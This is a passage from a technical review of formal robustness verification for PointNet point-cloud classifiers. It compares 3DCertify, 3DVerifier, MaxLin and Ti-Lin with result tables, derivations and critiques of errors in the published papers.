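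Group size made no difference to the share of objects certified within the range that Lorenz and colleagues could test. On clouds of 64 points under rotations of up to 3°, 3DCertify certified 93.5% of the objects with groups of 4, 8 and 12, taking 56, 76 and 119 seconds on average. Larger groups took more than three hours per cloud. Small groups are therefore the sensible choice. One hull over all the inputs should in theory give the tightest bound, but this test can't be used to determine how many objects it would have certified.

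To measure the benefit of the new max-pool rule, Lorenz and colleagues ran the same verifier with their rule, DeepPoly's, and the one from CNN-Cert, an earlier verifier for convolutional networks. They tested rotations about the vertical axis of up to 3° in either direction. They did not split this range into smaller pieces, although doing so would have tightened the bounds. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified objects that were certified.

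| Points | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert's rule | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| DeepPoly's rule | 95.1 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 72.2 | 51.1 | 39.3 | 28.1 |
| 3DCertify's rule | 97.5 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 81.1 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 37.1 |

The new rule is never worse than DeepPoly's, and its largest lead is 15.6 percentage points, for clouds of 256 points. At 1,024 points, the usual size for ModelNet40, it certifies 37.1%, compared with 28.1% for DeepPoly's rule. All percentages come from one random sample of 100 test objects, so this gain of nine percentage points is about eight objects.

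Even the better rule certifies far fewer objects as the clouds grow. The near ties between upper limits are a likely cause, but Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate network for each cloud size, so differences between the networks may also contribute. The rule also raised the certified share at ε = 0.01 from 33.3% to 38.3% on an image classifier with two max-pool layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Later max-pool rules such as MaxLin, from *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), build on the 3DCertify framework and are designed to be tighter and faster.

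### Shifting every point by up to 0.01

Independent shifts of the points are harder to certify than a rotation, which has a single parameter. A verifier can split a range of angles into pieces and certify each one separately. But a cloud of 64 points has 192 coordinates, and halving each coordinate's interval would produce $2^{192}$ boxes, so the verifier's bounds must be tight enough to certify the whole box at once.

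Lorenz and colleagues tested point-wise ℓ∞ perturbations of ε = 0.01 on networks they had trained in three ways. Natural training uses only the original clouds. Adversarial training uses clouds attacked with a single gradient step, which they chose because stronger attacks would have taken too long. Provable training, here interval-bound training, minimises a loss computed from guaranteed bounds. In half of the networks, they replaced the max pool with an average pool.

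| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 points (%) | Accuracy, 256 points (%) | Certified, 64 points (%) | Certified, 256 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Natural | 85.7 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Max | Adversarial | 84.4 | 85.6 | 22.2 | 3.2 |
| Max | Interval-bound | 77.6 | 79.1 | 91.4 | 84.7 |
| Average | Natural | 81.9 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | Adversarial | 80.1 | 80.7 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
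| Average | Interval-bound | 72.7 | 72.6 | 85.3 | 76.7 |

Without robust training, 3DCertify certified none of the clouds. Loose bounds could be the reason, but the comparison does not report accuracy under attack, so it is unclear how much of this result is due to the verifier.

Max pooling makes certification harder, most clearly in the adversarially trained networks. When the clouds grow from 64 to 256 points, the certified share falls from 22.2% to 3.2% with max pooling, but only from 47.7% to 43.7% with average pooling. DeepPoly represents an average exactly, whatever the number of points. Average pooling would be the better choice if only ease of verification mattered.

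Interval-bound training reverses that ranking. With max pooling at 64 points, it raises the certified share to 91.4%, while accuracy drops from 85.7% to 77.6%. Average pooling now does worse on both measures, with a certified accuracy of about 62%, compared with 71% for max pooling. Lorenz and colleagues say average pooling benefits less because the intervals used in training are less precise for an average than for a maximum.

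The same approach worked on clouds of 2,048 points, where a network with max pooling reached 77.4% accuracy and a certified share of 94.9%. The certified share is 3.5 percentage points higher than at 64 points, but this difference is within the sampling error because each share is based on roughly 80 correctly classified objects. Still, the result shows that a cloud's size alone does not prevent certification, even though the box at 2,048 points has 6,144 dimensions.

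Lorenz and colleagues say these boxes correspond to the Hausdorff distance used in the attack literature, but the certificates by themselves cover only one-to-one shifts of the points.

### Interval-bound training

Interval-bound training uses a cruder method than DeepPoly's. It gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit and keeps no lines at all. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) worked out the recipe for image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. If the inputs of a linear layer $Wz+b$ lie in a box with centre $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs lie in a box with

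$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU or a max pool, the program applies the function to the lower limits and to the upper limits. At the output, it forms the worst-case scores $\hat z(\varepsilon)$, in which the true class has its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. Training then minimises

$$\kappa\,\ell(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon),y),$$

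where $y$ is now the true label, $z$ contains the ordinary scores, and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. A small second term means that the network's scores for the training example are good even in the worst case that the intervals allow.

The intervals of an untrained network are so wide that starting with the full perturbation makes training unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training, then slowly raise ε to its target and lower κ to one half. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two extra runs of the network. On a small MNIST network, one pass over the training data took 3.5 seconds with the bounds, 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven attack steps.

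Such loose bounds produce networks that are easy to certify because the looseness depends on the weights, which training can change. In the small network above, without its ReLUs, $b_1=a_1+a_2=2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. Intervals give −4 to 4, because they don't account for $x_2$ cancelling. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) call the ratio between the true width and the interval width the tightness, which is one half here. They proved that, for a network of two linear layers, intervals are exact only if nothing cancels, which means that for each input and output, the products of the weights along all connecting paths must have the same sign.

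Interval-bound training pushes a network towards this condition. Mao and colleagues found that it made the intervals of image classifiers almost exact, whereas training methods that do not use intervals barely tightened them. Their analysis also explains why accuracy falls. If two linear layers without zero weights connect $d$ inputs to $d$ outputs, the combined matrix has $d^2$ signs, but only $2d-1$ of them can be chosen freely if the network satisfies the condition. With 100 inputs, that is 199 signs out of 10,000. A network with this restriction cannot fit the data as well, which is consistent with PointNet's loss of eight percentage points of accuracy on 64-point clouds.

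A better verifier gains little on a network whose interval bounds are already tight. Gowal and colleagues compared interval bounds with a solver that needs far more computation and gives exact answers when time allows. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the intervals guaranteed an error rate of at most 8.21%, and the solver lowered this only to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, at the small perturbation of 2/255, the solver lowered the bound from 55.88% to 49.98%, so a better verifier can still help.

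The PointNet results also suggest that training affects certification more than the choice of verification method does. Changing the training raised the certified share from 0% to 91.4% on 64-point clouds, while the better max-pool rule added at most 15.6 percentage points. These gains were measured under different perturbations, so they are only roughly comparable. When Lorenz and colleagues replaced DeepPoly with another verifier, LiRPA, for rotations of up to 1°, the certified share fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%.

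Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training with tighter relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with loose intervals. The usual explanation is that tighter relaxations add discontinuities to the loss, which make it harder to minimise. The best current methods for image classifiers still use intervals, but combine them with adversarial training to recover some accuracy. 3DCertify's networks predate most of these methods and use the original interval training method.

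In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several interval-based methods with equal care on image benchmarks and found that recent progress was smaller than the original papers had suggested. They argue against judging a method by one pair of numbers, because changing its settings can trade accuracy for certified robustness. The 64-point PointNet's 77.6% accuracy and 91.4% certified share are such a pair. Training with a larger κ or a smaller ε would probably give a more accurate network with fewer certificates.

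## 3DVerifier: adding T-Nets and other norms

The PointNets that Lorenz and colleagues certified had no T-Nets, and their certificates for independent shifts covered only ℓ∞ perturbations. Mu and colleagues built 3DVerifier to remove both limits. It encloses each ReLU between the same two lines as 3DCertify and uses the same back-substitution. It adds a rule for products of two uncertain quantities and a formula that turns the final linear bound into a certificate for the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

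### Two planes around a product

When the network multiplies a point by the T-Net's matrix, each new coordinate is a sum of products $xy$, where $x$ is an old coordinate and $y$ is an entry of the matrix. Both factors are uncertain, so the verifier has to enclose $xy$ between two planes over the rectangle formed by their ranges.

Suppose that $l_x\le x\le u_x$ and $l_y\le y\le u_y$. Then $x-l_x$, $y-l_y$ and $u_y-y$ are all at least zero, and so are their products:

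$$(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0,\qquad (x-l_x)(u_y-y)\ge 0.$$

Multiplying out and solving for $xy$ gives

$$l_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_xl_y\;\le\;xy\;\le\;u_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_xu_y .$$

If a coordinate $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a matrix entry $y$ between 0.8 and 1.2, the product $xy$ is bounded below by the plane $0.8x+0.4y-0.32$ and above by $1.2x+0.4y-0.48$. At the centre of the rectangle, where $xy=0.5$, the planes give 0.48 and 0.52. At the corner (0.6, 1.2), where $xy=0.72$, the upper plane is exact but the lower one gives 0.64.

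The lower plane's error, meaning the gap between it and the product, is exactly $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$, so it is at most the product of the two interval widths, here $0.2\times0.4=0.08$. The same limit holds for the upper plane. Halving both intervals cuts the largest error to a quarter, and the bounds would be exact if the matrix did not change at all.

Starting from $u_x-x$ instead of $x-l_x$ gives a second pair of planes. Mu (2023), in *Assessment of the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)*, calls the four planes the McCormick envelope. Back-substitution can use only one lower and one upper plane, so Mu and colleagues seek the planes that minimize the volume between each plane and the surface $xy$. The two lower planes give equal volumes, as do the two upper planes, so they use the first pair. The second pair could still give a better bound for a particular score difference.

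### Combining forward and backward propagation

Ordinary back-substitution takes a lot of computation at a product because it has to continue through both factors. One factor is the T-Net's output, so the verifier would have to go back through the whole T-Net for every neuron in every later layer.

3DVerifier substitutes back from the multiplication layer to the input only once. In this forward step, it bounds both factors by linear functions of the input points, inserts these functions into the two planes, and stores the resulting bounds on the product in terms of the input. For a later neuron, the verifier substitutes back only as far as the multiplication layer, then uses the stored functions to get bounds in terms of the input. Mu and colleagues adapted both the planes and this shortcut from a verifier for transformers by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020).

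The shortcut can reduce precision. If two products share a matrix entry, full back-substitution adds up that entry's coefficients before a line is chosen, so opposite effects can cancel. They can't cancel in the stored functions, because a line has already been chosen separately for each product.

Mu and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\begin{aligned}
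r_1&=\max(0,\,p_1+p_2), & r_2&=\max(0,\,p_2-p_1), & q&=r_1+r_2,\\
s_1&=q\,p_1, & s_2&=r_2\,p_2-s_1.
\end{aligned}$$

The input (1, 0) gives the scores $s_1=1$ and $s_2=-1$. If both inputs may move by up to 1, back-substitution gives $p_1+p_2\le q\le \tfrac12p_1+p_2+\tfrac32$, so $q$ is at least −1. The product rule then gives

$$-p_1\;\le\;s_1\;\le\;2q-p_1+2\;\le\;2p_2+5 .$$

The verifier stores the outer functions, which depend only on the inputs. They bound $s_1$ between −2 and 7, but its true range is 0 to 6.

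No certificate exists at this size, because the input (0, 1) gives $s_1=0$ and $s_2=1$. For smaller shifts, the relaxation lets the method certify the network only up to ε = 0.5, although the label holds up to ε = 5/6. Up to 0.5, the second ReLU is always zero and the first is always active, so the bounds on $q$ are exact. Above 0.5, the lower bound on $q$ is $1-2\varepsilon$, which is negative, although $q$ never is. The product rule carries this error into the bounds on $s_1$.

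### Three norms and a binary search

After back-substitution, the verifier has a lower bound $c+a\cdot\delta$ on the margin between two scores, where the vector $\delta$ contains the shifts of all coordinates. The most that a shift with $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$ can subtract is

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert a\rVert_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

The norm with index $q$ is called the dual norm. For ℓ∞ shifts it is the sum of the absolute coefficients, for ℓ2 shifts it is their Euclidean length, and for ℓ1 shifts it is the largest absolute coefficient. With $a=(3,-4)$, the losses are 7ε, 5ε and 4ε. An ℓ∞ attacker can move both coordinates by ε, while an ℓ1 attacker does best to use the whole budget on the second one.

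The intervals inside the network depend on ε, so the verifier uses binary search to look for the largest safe radius rather than solving this formula directly. It computes all bounds for one ε, then tries a larger value if the certificate holds and a smaller one if it fails. Mu and colleagues start at 0.05 and allow ten steps. The verifier reports the largest ε that passed, which also covers every smaller perturbation. If the search misses a larger certifiable value, the reported radius is too small but still sound.

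### Results without T-Nets

Mu and colleagues drew 100 test clouds at random from ModelNet40 and used the same clouds throughout, with 64, 512 or 1,024 points per cloud. They ran everything on a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processor with 512 GB of memory. For comparison, they attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within a size limit, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for the smallest successful shift.

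The table gives average certified radii. The attack column contains the smaller of the two attacks' average ℓ∞ sizes, and the times are for one step of the ℓ∞ search.

| Points, pooling, layers | Accuracy (%) | 3DVerifier ℓ∞ | 3DCertify ℓ∞ | Attack ℓ∞ | 3DVerifier ℓ2 | 3DVerifier ℓ1 | Seconds, 3DVerifier / 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, average, 5 | 70.1 | 0.0122 | 0.0080 | 0.0222 | 0.0433 | 0.0553 | 0.51 / 1.59 |
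| 64, average, 9 | 79.3 | 0.0044 | 0.0034 | 0.0166 | 0.0146 | 0.0188 | 8.87 / 92.08 |
| 64, max, 5 | 73.6 | 0.0137 | 0.0079 | 0.0222 | 0.0481 | 0.0649 | 0.40 / 0.54 |
| 64, max, 9 | 81.2 | 0.0051 | 0.0036 | 0.0201 | 0.0209 | 0.0288 | 8.33 / 51.43 |
| 512, average, 5 | 73.0 | 0.0104 | 0.0063 | 0.0221 | 0.0427 | 0.0648 | 15.27 / 100.44 |
| 512, max, 5 | 78.3 | 0.0108 | 0.0070 | 0.0243 | 0.0313 | 0.0407 | 7.65 / 18.52 |
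| 512, max, 9 | 82.1 | 0.0048 | – | 0.0153 | 0.0159 | 0.0196 | 60.22 / – |
| 1,024, average, 5 | 72.6 | 0.0145 | – | 0.0356 | 0.0471 | 0.0544 | 43.05 / – |
| 1,024, max, 5 | 77.8 | 0.0135 | 0.0085 | 0.0345 | 0.0393 | 0.0500 | 14.37 / 21.01 |

The ℓ∞ certificates are fairly tight. The average attack is 1.6 to 3.9 times as large as the average certified radius, with the wider gaps in the nine-layer networks. With max pooling at 64 points, going from five to nine layers cuts the certified radius from 0.0137 to 0.0051, while the attack size hardly changes. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from looser bounds rather than a more fragile network.

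The gap between attacks and certified radii is larger for the other norms. At 1,024 points with max pooling, the smaller attack average is about 7 times the certified radius for ℓ2 and about 49 times for ℓ1. One likely reason is that the verifier bounds each point's features separately before the pool. All the points share one perturbation budget, so at most one can use all of it, but the intervals allow every point to do so. The dual norm accounts for the shared budget only at the end, after the verifier has used these overly wide intervals to choose its linear ReLU bounds.

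3DVerifier is faster than 3DCertify in every row that gives times for both. The largest speed-up is about tenfold, for the nine-layer network with average pooling. 3DCertify stopped after a few clouds on the two networks for which it has no figures. On ten clouds per network, it took 487 and 472 seconds per step, compared with 58 and 50 for 3DVerifier.

The larger radii are harder to explain than the speed. With average pooling, ReLUs are the only nonlinear layers, and both programs treat them the same way, so the radii should agree. Yet 3DVerifier's are 29% to 65% larger, and Mu and colleagues don't explain the gap. A different choice of wrong classes could produce it, because ruling out one wrong class is easier than ruling out all 39. Their formula compares the true class with one target class at a time. They repeated the 64-point comparison on 1,000 clouds and found similar averages,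 so the small sample is not the cause.

### Results with T-Nets

No earlier verifier covered T-Nets, so the only comparison here is with the CW attack. Mu and colleagues left out PGD because it was slow and succeeded on fewer than 10% of the clouds.

| Points, pooling, layers | Accuracy (%) | Certified ℓ∞ | CW ℓ∞ | Certified ℓ2 | CW ℓ2 | Certified ℓ1 | Seconds per ℓ∞ step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
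| 64, average, 5 | 70.7 | 0.341 | 0.727 | 0.862 | 1.700 | 1.479 | 0.12 |
| 64, average, 9 | 80.2 | 0.316 | 0.832 | 0.588 | 2.164 | 1.115 | 2.98 |
| 64, average, 13 | 84.1 | 0.248 | 0.792 | 0.466 | 3.310 | 0.857 | 23.98 |
| 64, max, 5 | 74.6 | 0.554 | 0.791 | 1.118 | 2.133 | 1.650 | 0.43 |
| 64, max, 9 | 81.9 | 0.541 | 0.846 | 0.897 | 2.554 | 1.326 | 4.26 |
| 64, max, 13 | 86.8 | 0.122 | 0.218 | 0.494 | 1.285 | 0.615 | 24.42 |
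| 512, average, 9 | 73.5 | 0.231 | 0.395 | 1.196 | 3.106 | 1.622 | 71.26 |
| 512, max, 9 | 84.6 | 0.109 | 0.693 | 0.272 | 0.882 | 0.345 | 55.78 |
| 1,024, average, 9 | 71.5 | 0.406 | 0.721 | 1.142 | 1.459 | 1.574 | 129.41 |
| 1,024, max, 9 | 80.2 | 0.374 | 0.758 | 0.959 | 1.591 | 1.253 | 128.22 |

At 1,024 points, a search step takes about 128 seconds, so ten steps take about 21 minutes per cloud. The T-Net does not add much time. At 512 points with max pooling, a step takes 56 seconds for the nine-layer network with a T-Net and 60 seconds for the one without. The layer counts may not be comparable, though, because Mu's thesis lists the same T-Net results under 8, 12 and 15 layers instead of 5, 9 and 13.

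Mu and colleagues call these networks full PointNets, but they are simpler than the original. The layer list for one of them contains a single T-Net, placed before the shared layers, which have widths of 32, 64 and 512. The number of trainable parameters, 645,425, shows that this T-Net predicts a 3×3 matrix. It is exactly the number for a network with these shared layers, dense layers of 512 and 256, and one T-Net with nine outputs, provided the T-Net's own dense layers have widths of 256 and 128 rather than the listed 256 and 512. The network lacks the original PointNet's second T-Net, which predicts a 64×64 matrix and would be much harder to bound, because each transformed feature would be a sum of 64 uncertain products instead of three.

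Mu and colleagues report that the T-Net raises the classifier's training accuracy from 72.9% to 81.3%. Adding ordinary layers instead gives only 74.1%, even though that network has more parameters.

### Whole-cloud or per-point radii

The published formulas and tables allow several consistency checks that Mu and colleagues do not perform. One check shows that the text uses a per-point budget, but the printed formula for ℓ2 is valid only for a whole-cloud budget. The same mismatch affects ℓ1, where reading a whole-cloud radius as a per-point one can overstate the guarantee by a factor of up to $N$.

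The tables support the whole-cloud reading. A Euclidean ball of radius ρ around each point contains a box of half-width $\rho/\sqrt3$. If the ℓ2 radii were per-point limits, the average of 1.196 for the 512-point network with average pooling would therefore guarantee that coordinate shifts of up to 0.69 on average are harmless. But the CW attack fooled that network with shifts of up to 0.395 on average. The 64-point network with 13 layers and max pooling shows the same conflict, with an implied safe shift of 0.285 and an attack average of 0.218. The per-point reading could be correct only if the attack averages left out many robust clouds on which the attack failed.

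If the ℓ2 figures are read as whole-cloud radii, they measure the same kind of quantity as the radii from Gaussian smoothing, but they guarantee only small movements when all points move at once. With 1,024 points, a radius of 0.959 allows every point to move by up to 0.959/√1,024, or about 0.03, without changing the classification. The ℓ∞ certificate of 0.374 for the same network is far stronger for such movements, since it allows every point to move by at least 0.374 in any direction.

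### The printed rule for max pooling

Let $p_1,\dots,p_N$ now be the inputs of a max pool. If no input is certain to be the largest, Mu and colleagues print the bounds

$$p_j\;\le\;\max_i p_i\;\le\;p_k ,$$

where $j$ is the input with the largest lower limit and $k$ is the one with the largest upper limit. The lower bound is correct, but the upper one is not. Let $p_1$ lie between 0 and 1 and $p_2$ between −5 and 2, so that $k=2$. If $p_1=1$ and $p_2=-5$, the maximum is 1, but the rule says that it is at most −5.

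A verifier that used this rule would be unsound and could certify clouds that the classifier gets wrong after an allowed shift. The mistake may be only in the text. Mu and colleagues say they based the rule on the work of Singh and colleagues, whose upper bound is the constant $u_k$, the upper limit of $p_k$. Replacing $p_k$ with $u_k$ makes the rule correct. The paper has other slips of this kind. For instance, it gives 3DVerifier's advantage in the 512-point row with average pooling as 15.5%, although the two radii differ by 65%.

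However, the journal version and Mu's thesis both repeat the rule unchanged. Lancaster University's *Verifying 3D Point Cloud Machine Learning Models* says the source code is public, and only the code can show which bound the tool computes. The published texts do not establish whether the max-pooling results are sound.

The results for average pooling without T-Nets do not depend on this rule. Results with T-Nets might depend on it even when the main network uses average pooling, because the listed T-Net has its own global max pool.

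### A certified minimum above an attack

If a verifier is sound, the smallest certified radius in a set of clouds can't exceed the smallest successful attack on the same clouds.

The July 2022 preprint violates this condition in one place. For the 64-point, five-layer network with a T-Net and average pooling, it gives a smallest certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.021 and a smallest CW attack of about 0.01. If both numbers were right, at least one certificate would be false.

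Mu's thesis has the same averages for this network but gives 0.011 as the certified minimum and 0.021 as the attack minimum. This order is consistent with soundness, and the simplest explanation is that the preprint swapped the two numbers. But the thesis does not mention a correction, and its tables contain errors. For the 512-point, nine-layer network without a T-Net, it lists a minimum ℓ∞ radius of 0.006, above its average of 0.0048, and the ℓ2 and ℓ1 minima also exceed their averages. The apparent false certificate is probably a misprint, but confirming this would require the original measurements.

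### Why the radii with T-Nets are so large

At 1,024 points with max pooling, the average ℓ∞ radius is 0.0135 without a T-Net and 0.374 with one, about 28 times as large. Across networks matched on listed number of layers, number of points and type of pooling, the radius is 23 to 106 times as large with a T-Net. Relaxation theory would suggest a smaller radius with a T-Net, because the product rule adds error. Extra layers also reduced the radius in the networks without T-Nets.

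Unsound bounds cannot fully explain the larger certificates, because the perturbations found by attacks grew too, and unsound bounds would not affect those. At 1,024 points, the average CW perturbation rose from 0.064 to 0.758. That figure is uncertain, since CW was often the weaker of the two ℓ∞ attacks on the networks without T-Nets, and PGD mostly failed on the networks with them.

How large these radii are relative to the clouds depends on the clouds' scale, which neither the preprint nor the thesis states. ModelNet40 clouds usually fit into a sphere of radius 1. If these do, a radius of 0.374 lets every coordinate of every point move by more than a third of the sphere's radius. Lorenz and colleagues could not certify any cloud at 0.01 without robust training, and Mu and colleagues mention no such training. Xiang and colleagues fooled PointNet with shifts whose Frobenius norm averaged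 0.30, less than a third of the ℓ2 radius of 0.959 certified here.

Comparing classes also casts doubt on the unit scale. If two correctly classified clouds have different labels, their certified ℓ∞ radii must add up to less than the largest coordinate difference between their matched points, even when the matching makes that difference as small as possible. Otherwise, some cloud on the straight path between them would lie in both certified boxes and need two labels. The 64-point, nine-layer network with max pooling has an average radius of 0.541, so typical clouds from different classes would have to differ by more than about 1.08 in some coordinate, even after the best matching. Inside a sphere of diameter 2, that would be surprising for an average over 40 classes, which include both desks and tables.

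Mu and colleagues used the same selection of clouds for both sets of networks, so a different scale would not by itself explain the jump. But a T-Net can enlarge or shrink an object, so if the clouds kept the mixed units of their CAD files, a network with a T-Net might tolerate shifts in proportion to each object's size, and a few very large objects could dominate the average. This conjecture would fit the spread of the radii. At 1,024 points, the average radius is 374 times the smallest with a T-Net and about 22 times without one. The coordinate ranges of the 100 clouds and the median radius would test the conjecture. Without the ranges, we cannot convert 0.374 or 0.959 into a fraction of an object's size.

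## Ti-Lin, MaxLin and general-purpose verifiers

3DCertify computes up to 9,216 convex hulls for a cloud of 64 points. Ti-Lin and MaxLin, two later rules for the max pool, do not need convex hulls. Each finds the inputs with the largest upper limits and uses a formula to compute a plane. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) introduced Ti-Lin for image classifiers in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, by an overlapping group of researchers, later introduced MaxLin. Both rules also run inside the 3DCertify framework, so they could be tested on PointNet.

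### MaxLin's upper bound

Let $p$ and $q$ be the inputs of a max pool with the largest and second-largest upper limits, $u_p$ and $u_q$, and let $y$ be the pooled value. If the lower limit $l_p$ is at least $u_q$, then $p$ always wins and $y=p$. Otherwise MaxLin uses

$$y\;\le\;u_q+\frac{u_p-u_q}{u_p-l_p}\,(p-l_p).$$

The proof that this is sound takes three lines:

1. The right-hand side is a straight line that rises from $u_q$ at $p=l_p$ to $u_p$ at $p=u_p$.
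2. If another input is the largest, $y$ is at most $u_q$, and the line is never below $u_q$.
3. If $p$ is the largest, $y=p$. The line starts above $p$, because $u_q>l_p$, and meets it at $u_p$, so it is never below $p$.

Lorenz and colleagues used an example in which $p$ lies between 0 and 1 and $q$ between −1 and 0.25. For these intervals, MaxLin gives $y\le 0.25+0.75\,p$, the same plane that 3DCertify keeps.

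The two methods agree here for a general reason. 3DCertify keeps the plane with the smallest maximum over the box, and that maximum can't be below $u_p$. When $p=u_p$, the pooled value is $u_p$ whatever the other inputs are, so a plane that never exceeds $u_p$ must depend on $p$ alone. It must also reach at least $u_q$ at $p=l_p$, and MaxLin's line is the lowest one that does. The formula therefore gives the plane that 3DCertify would select if it could compute a single hull over the whole cloud, but that hull is far too large to compute.

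3DCertify splits the inputs into groups instead, which can loosen the bound. Suppose three inputs have lower limits of 0 and upper limits of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. MaxLin gives $y\le 0.8+0.2\,p$, where $p$ is the first input. If 3DCertify grouped the first two inputs, it would bound their maximum $g$ by $g\le 0.8+0.2\,p$ and then use $y\le 0.6+0.4\,g$. Together these give $y\le 0.92+0.08\,p$, which is 0.92 at $p=0$, compared with 0.8 for MaxLin.

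### Tightness for one neuron and for a block

Ti-Lin's plane usually depends on two inputs. Let $s$ and $t$ be the positions of $p$ and $q$ within their intervals, from 0 at the lower limit to 1 at the upper limit. Let $c$ be the largest of three numbers: the third-largest upper limit, $l_p$ and $l_q$. When no input is certain to win, Ti-Lin's remaining three cases all reduce to

$$y\;\le\;c+(u_p-c)\,s+(u_q-c)\,t .$$

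For the pair of intervals above, this is $y\le 0.2+p+0.2\,q$, the plane that 3DCertify discards.

*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that Ti-Lin is "neuron-wise tightest", meaning that no other pair of linear bounds encloses a smaller volume around the maximum over the box of its inputs. For a given box, the volume under a plane depends only on the plane's height at the box's centre. The upper planes of Ti-Lin and MaxLin both have height $(u_p+u_q)/2$ there, and their lower bounds are identical because both rules use the input with the largest midpoint. MaxLin is therefore neuron-wise tightest too, although both papers present this property as what sets Ti-Lin apart.

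The two upper planes differ away from the centre:

$$\text{Ti-Lin}-\text{MaxLin}=(u_q-c)(s+t-1).$$

MaxLin is tighter when $p$ and $q$ are high in their intervals, and Ti-Lin is tighter when they are low.

This matters because a ReLU usually comes just before the max pool, as it does in PointNet. Back-substitution replaces each ReLU with its upper line, which raises $s$ and $t$ towards the region where MaxLin is tighter. "Block-wise tightest" refers to the volume around the ReLU and the max pool together, measured over the ReLU's inputs after this replacement. The MaxLin paper proves that its upper plane is optimal in this sense for the usual ReLU line. The printed proof ignores the plane's constant term, but the result is correct. At the centre of the ReLU's inputs, $s$ and $t$ are each at least one half, so Ti-Lin can be as tight as MaxLin but not tighter.

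MaxLin can lose this advantage in a branch-and-bound verifier, which splits a ReLU's input range at zero so that the ReLU is exactly linear on each half. Xiao and colleagues ran Ti-Lin and MaxLin inside α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier of this kind. On a six-layer image network, Ti-Lin certified 12 of 14 images, MaxLin certified eight, and α,β-CROWN's own max-pool rule certified one. In one case they traced step by step, MaxLin had the better bound before any splitting, but Ti-Lin had the better bound after further splitting.

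### Results on PointNet

The supplement to the MaxLin paper compares four max-pool rules on PointNets from the 3DCertify experiments, trained without robust training methods. The tests use 100 random ModelNet40 objects and point-wise ℓ∞ perturbations of ε = 0.005. The supplement reports its percentages as certified accuracy, but they work out only as fractions of the correctly classified objects, whose number is in the second column.

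| Points | Objects | DeepPoly (%) | 3DCertify (%) | Ti-Lin (%) | MaxLin (%) | Seconds per object, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 10 / 18 / 12 / 11 |
| 32 | 82 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 64.6 | 18 / 35 / 21 / 18 |
| 64 | 86 | 32.6 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 47.7 | 36 / 96 / 43 / 37 |
| 128 | 88 | 4.5 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 14.8 | 81 / 207 / 110 / 86 |
| 256 | 89 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 178 / 495 / 248 / 200 |

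MaxLin certifies at least as many objects as every other rule and takes about as long as DeepPoly. Its largest lead over 3DCertify is six objects, or seven percentage points, at 64 points. At 128 points, Ti-Lin certifies two objects and DeepPoly certifies four. Ti-Lin can do worse than DeepPoly because its plane, unlike MaxLin's, can rise above $u_p$, the constant that DeepPoly uses.

None of the rules works well on larger clouds. The best certified share falls from 74% at 16 points to 4.5% at 256, and the comparison does not include the usual 1,024 points. The MaxLin paper attributes the ties at 16 and 256 points to an ε too small to separate the tools. At 256 points, ε is more likely too large, since even the best rules certify only four objects.

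Xiao and colleagues tested Ti-Lin on some of the same networks and got a different ranking. 3DCertify certified no more objects than DeepPoly on any of the five PointNets, and Ti-Lin certified one more than either on four of them. They took correctly classified clouds from the first 100 inputs rather than from a random sample, which may explain the difference. The fifth network was trained with interval bounds, which leaves little room for a better rule to improve the result, and all three rules certified 88.3% of its objects at ε = 0.01.

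### What general-purpose verifiers support

Ti-Lin and MaxLin improve one layer of one architecture, whereas general-purpose verifiers aim to handle any network made of operations they support. auto_LiRPA, a software library, represents a PyTorch network as a graph of operations and derives bounds for every node, much as PyTorch derives gradients. It includes interval bounds, CROWN (equivalent to DeepPoly) and α-CROWN, which adjusts the relaxation slopes by gradient steps instead of fixing them in advance. α,β-CROWN builds on this library and adds branch and bound. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) reports that α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

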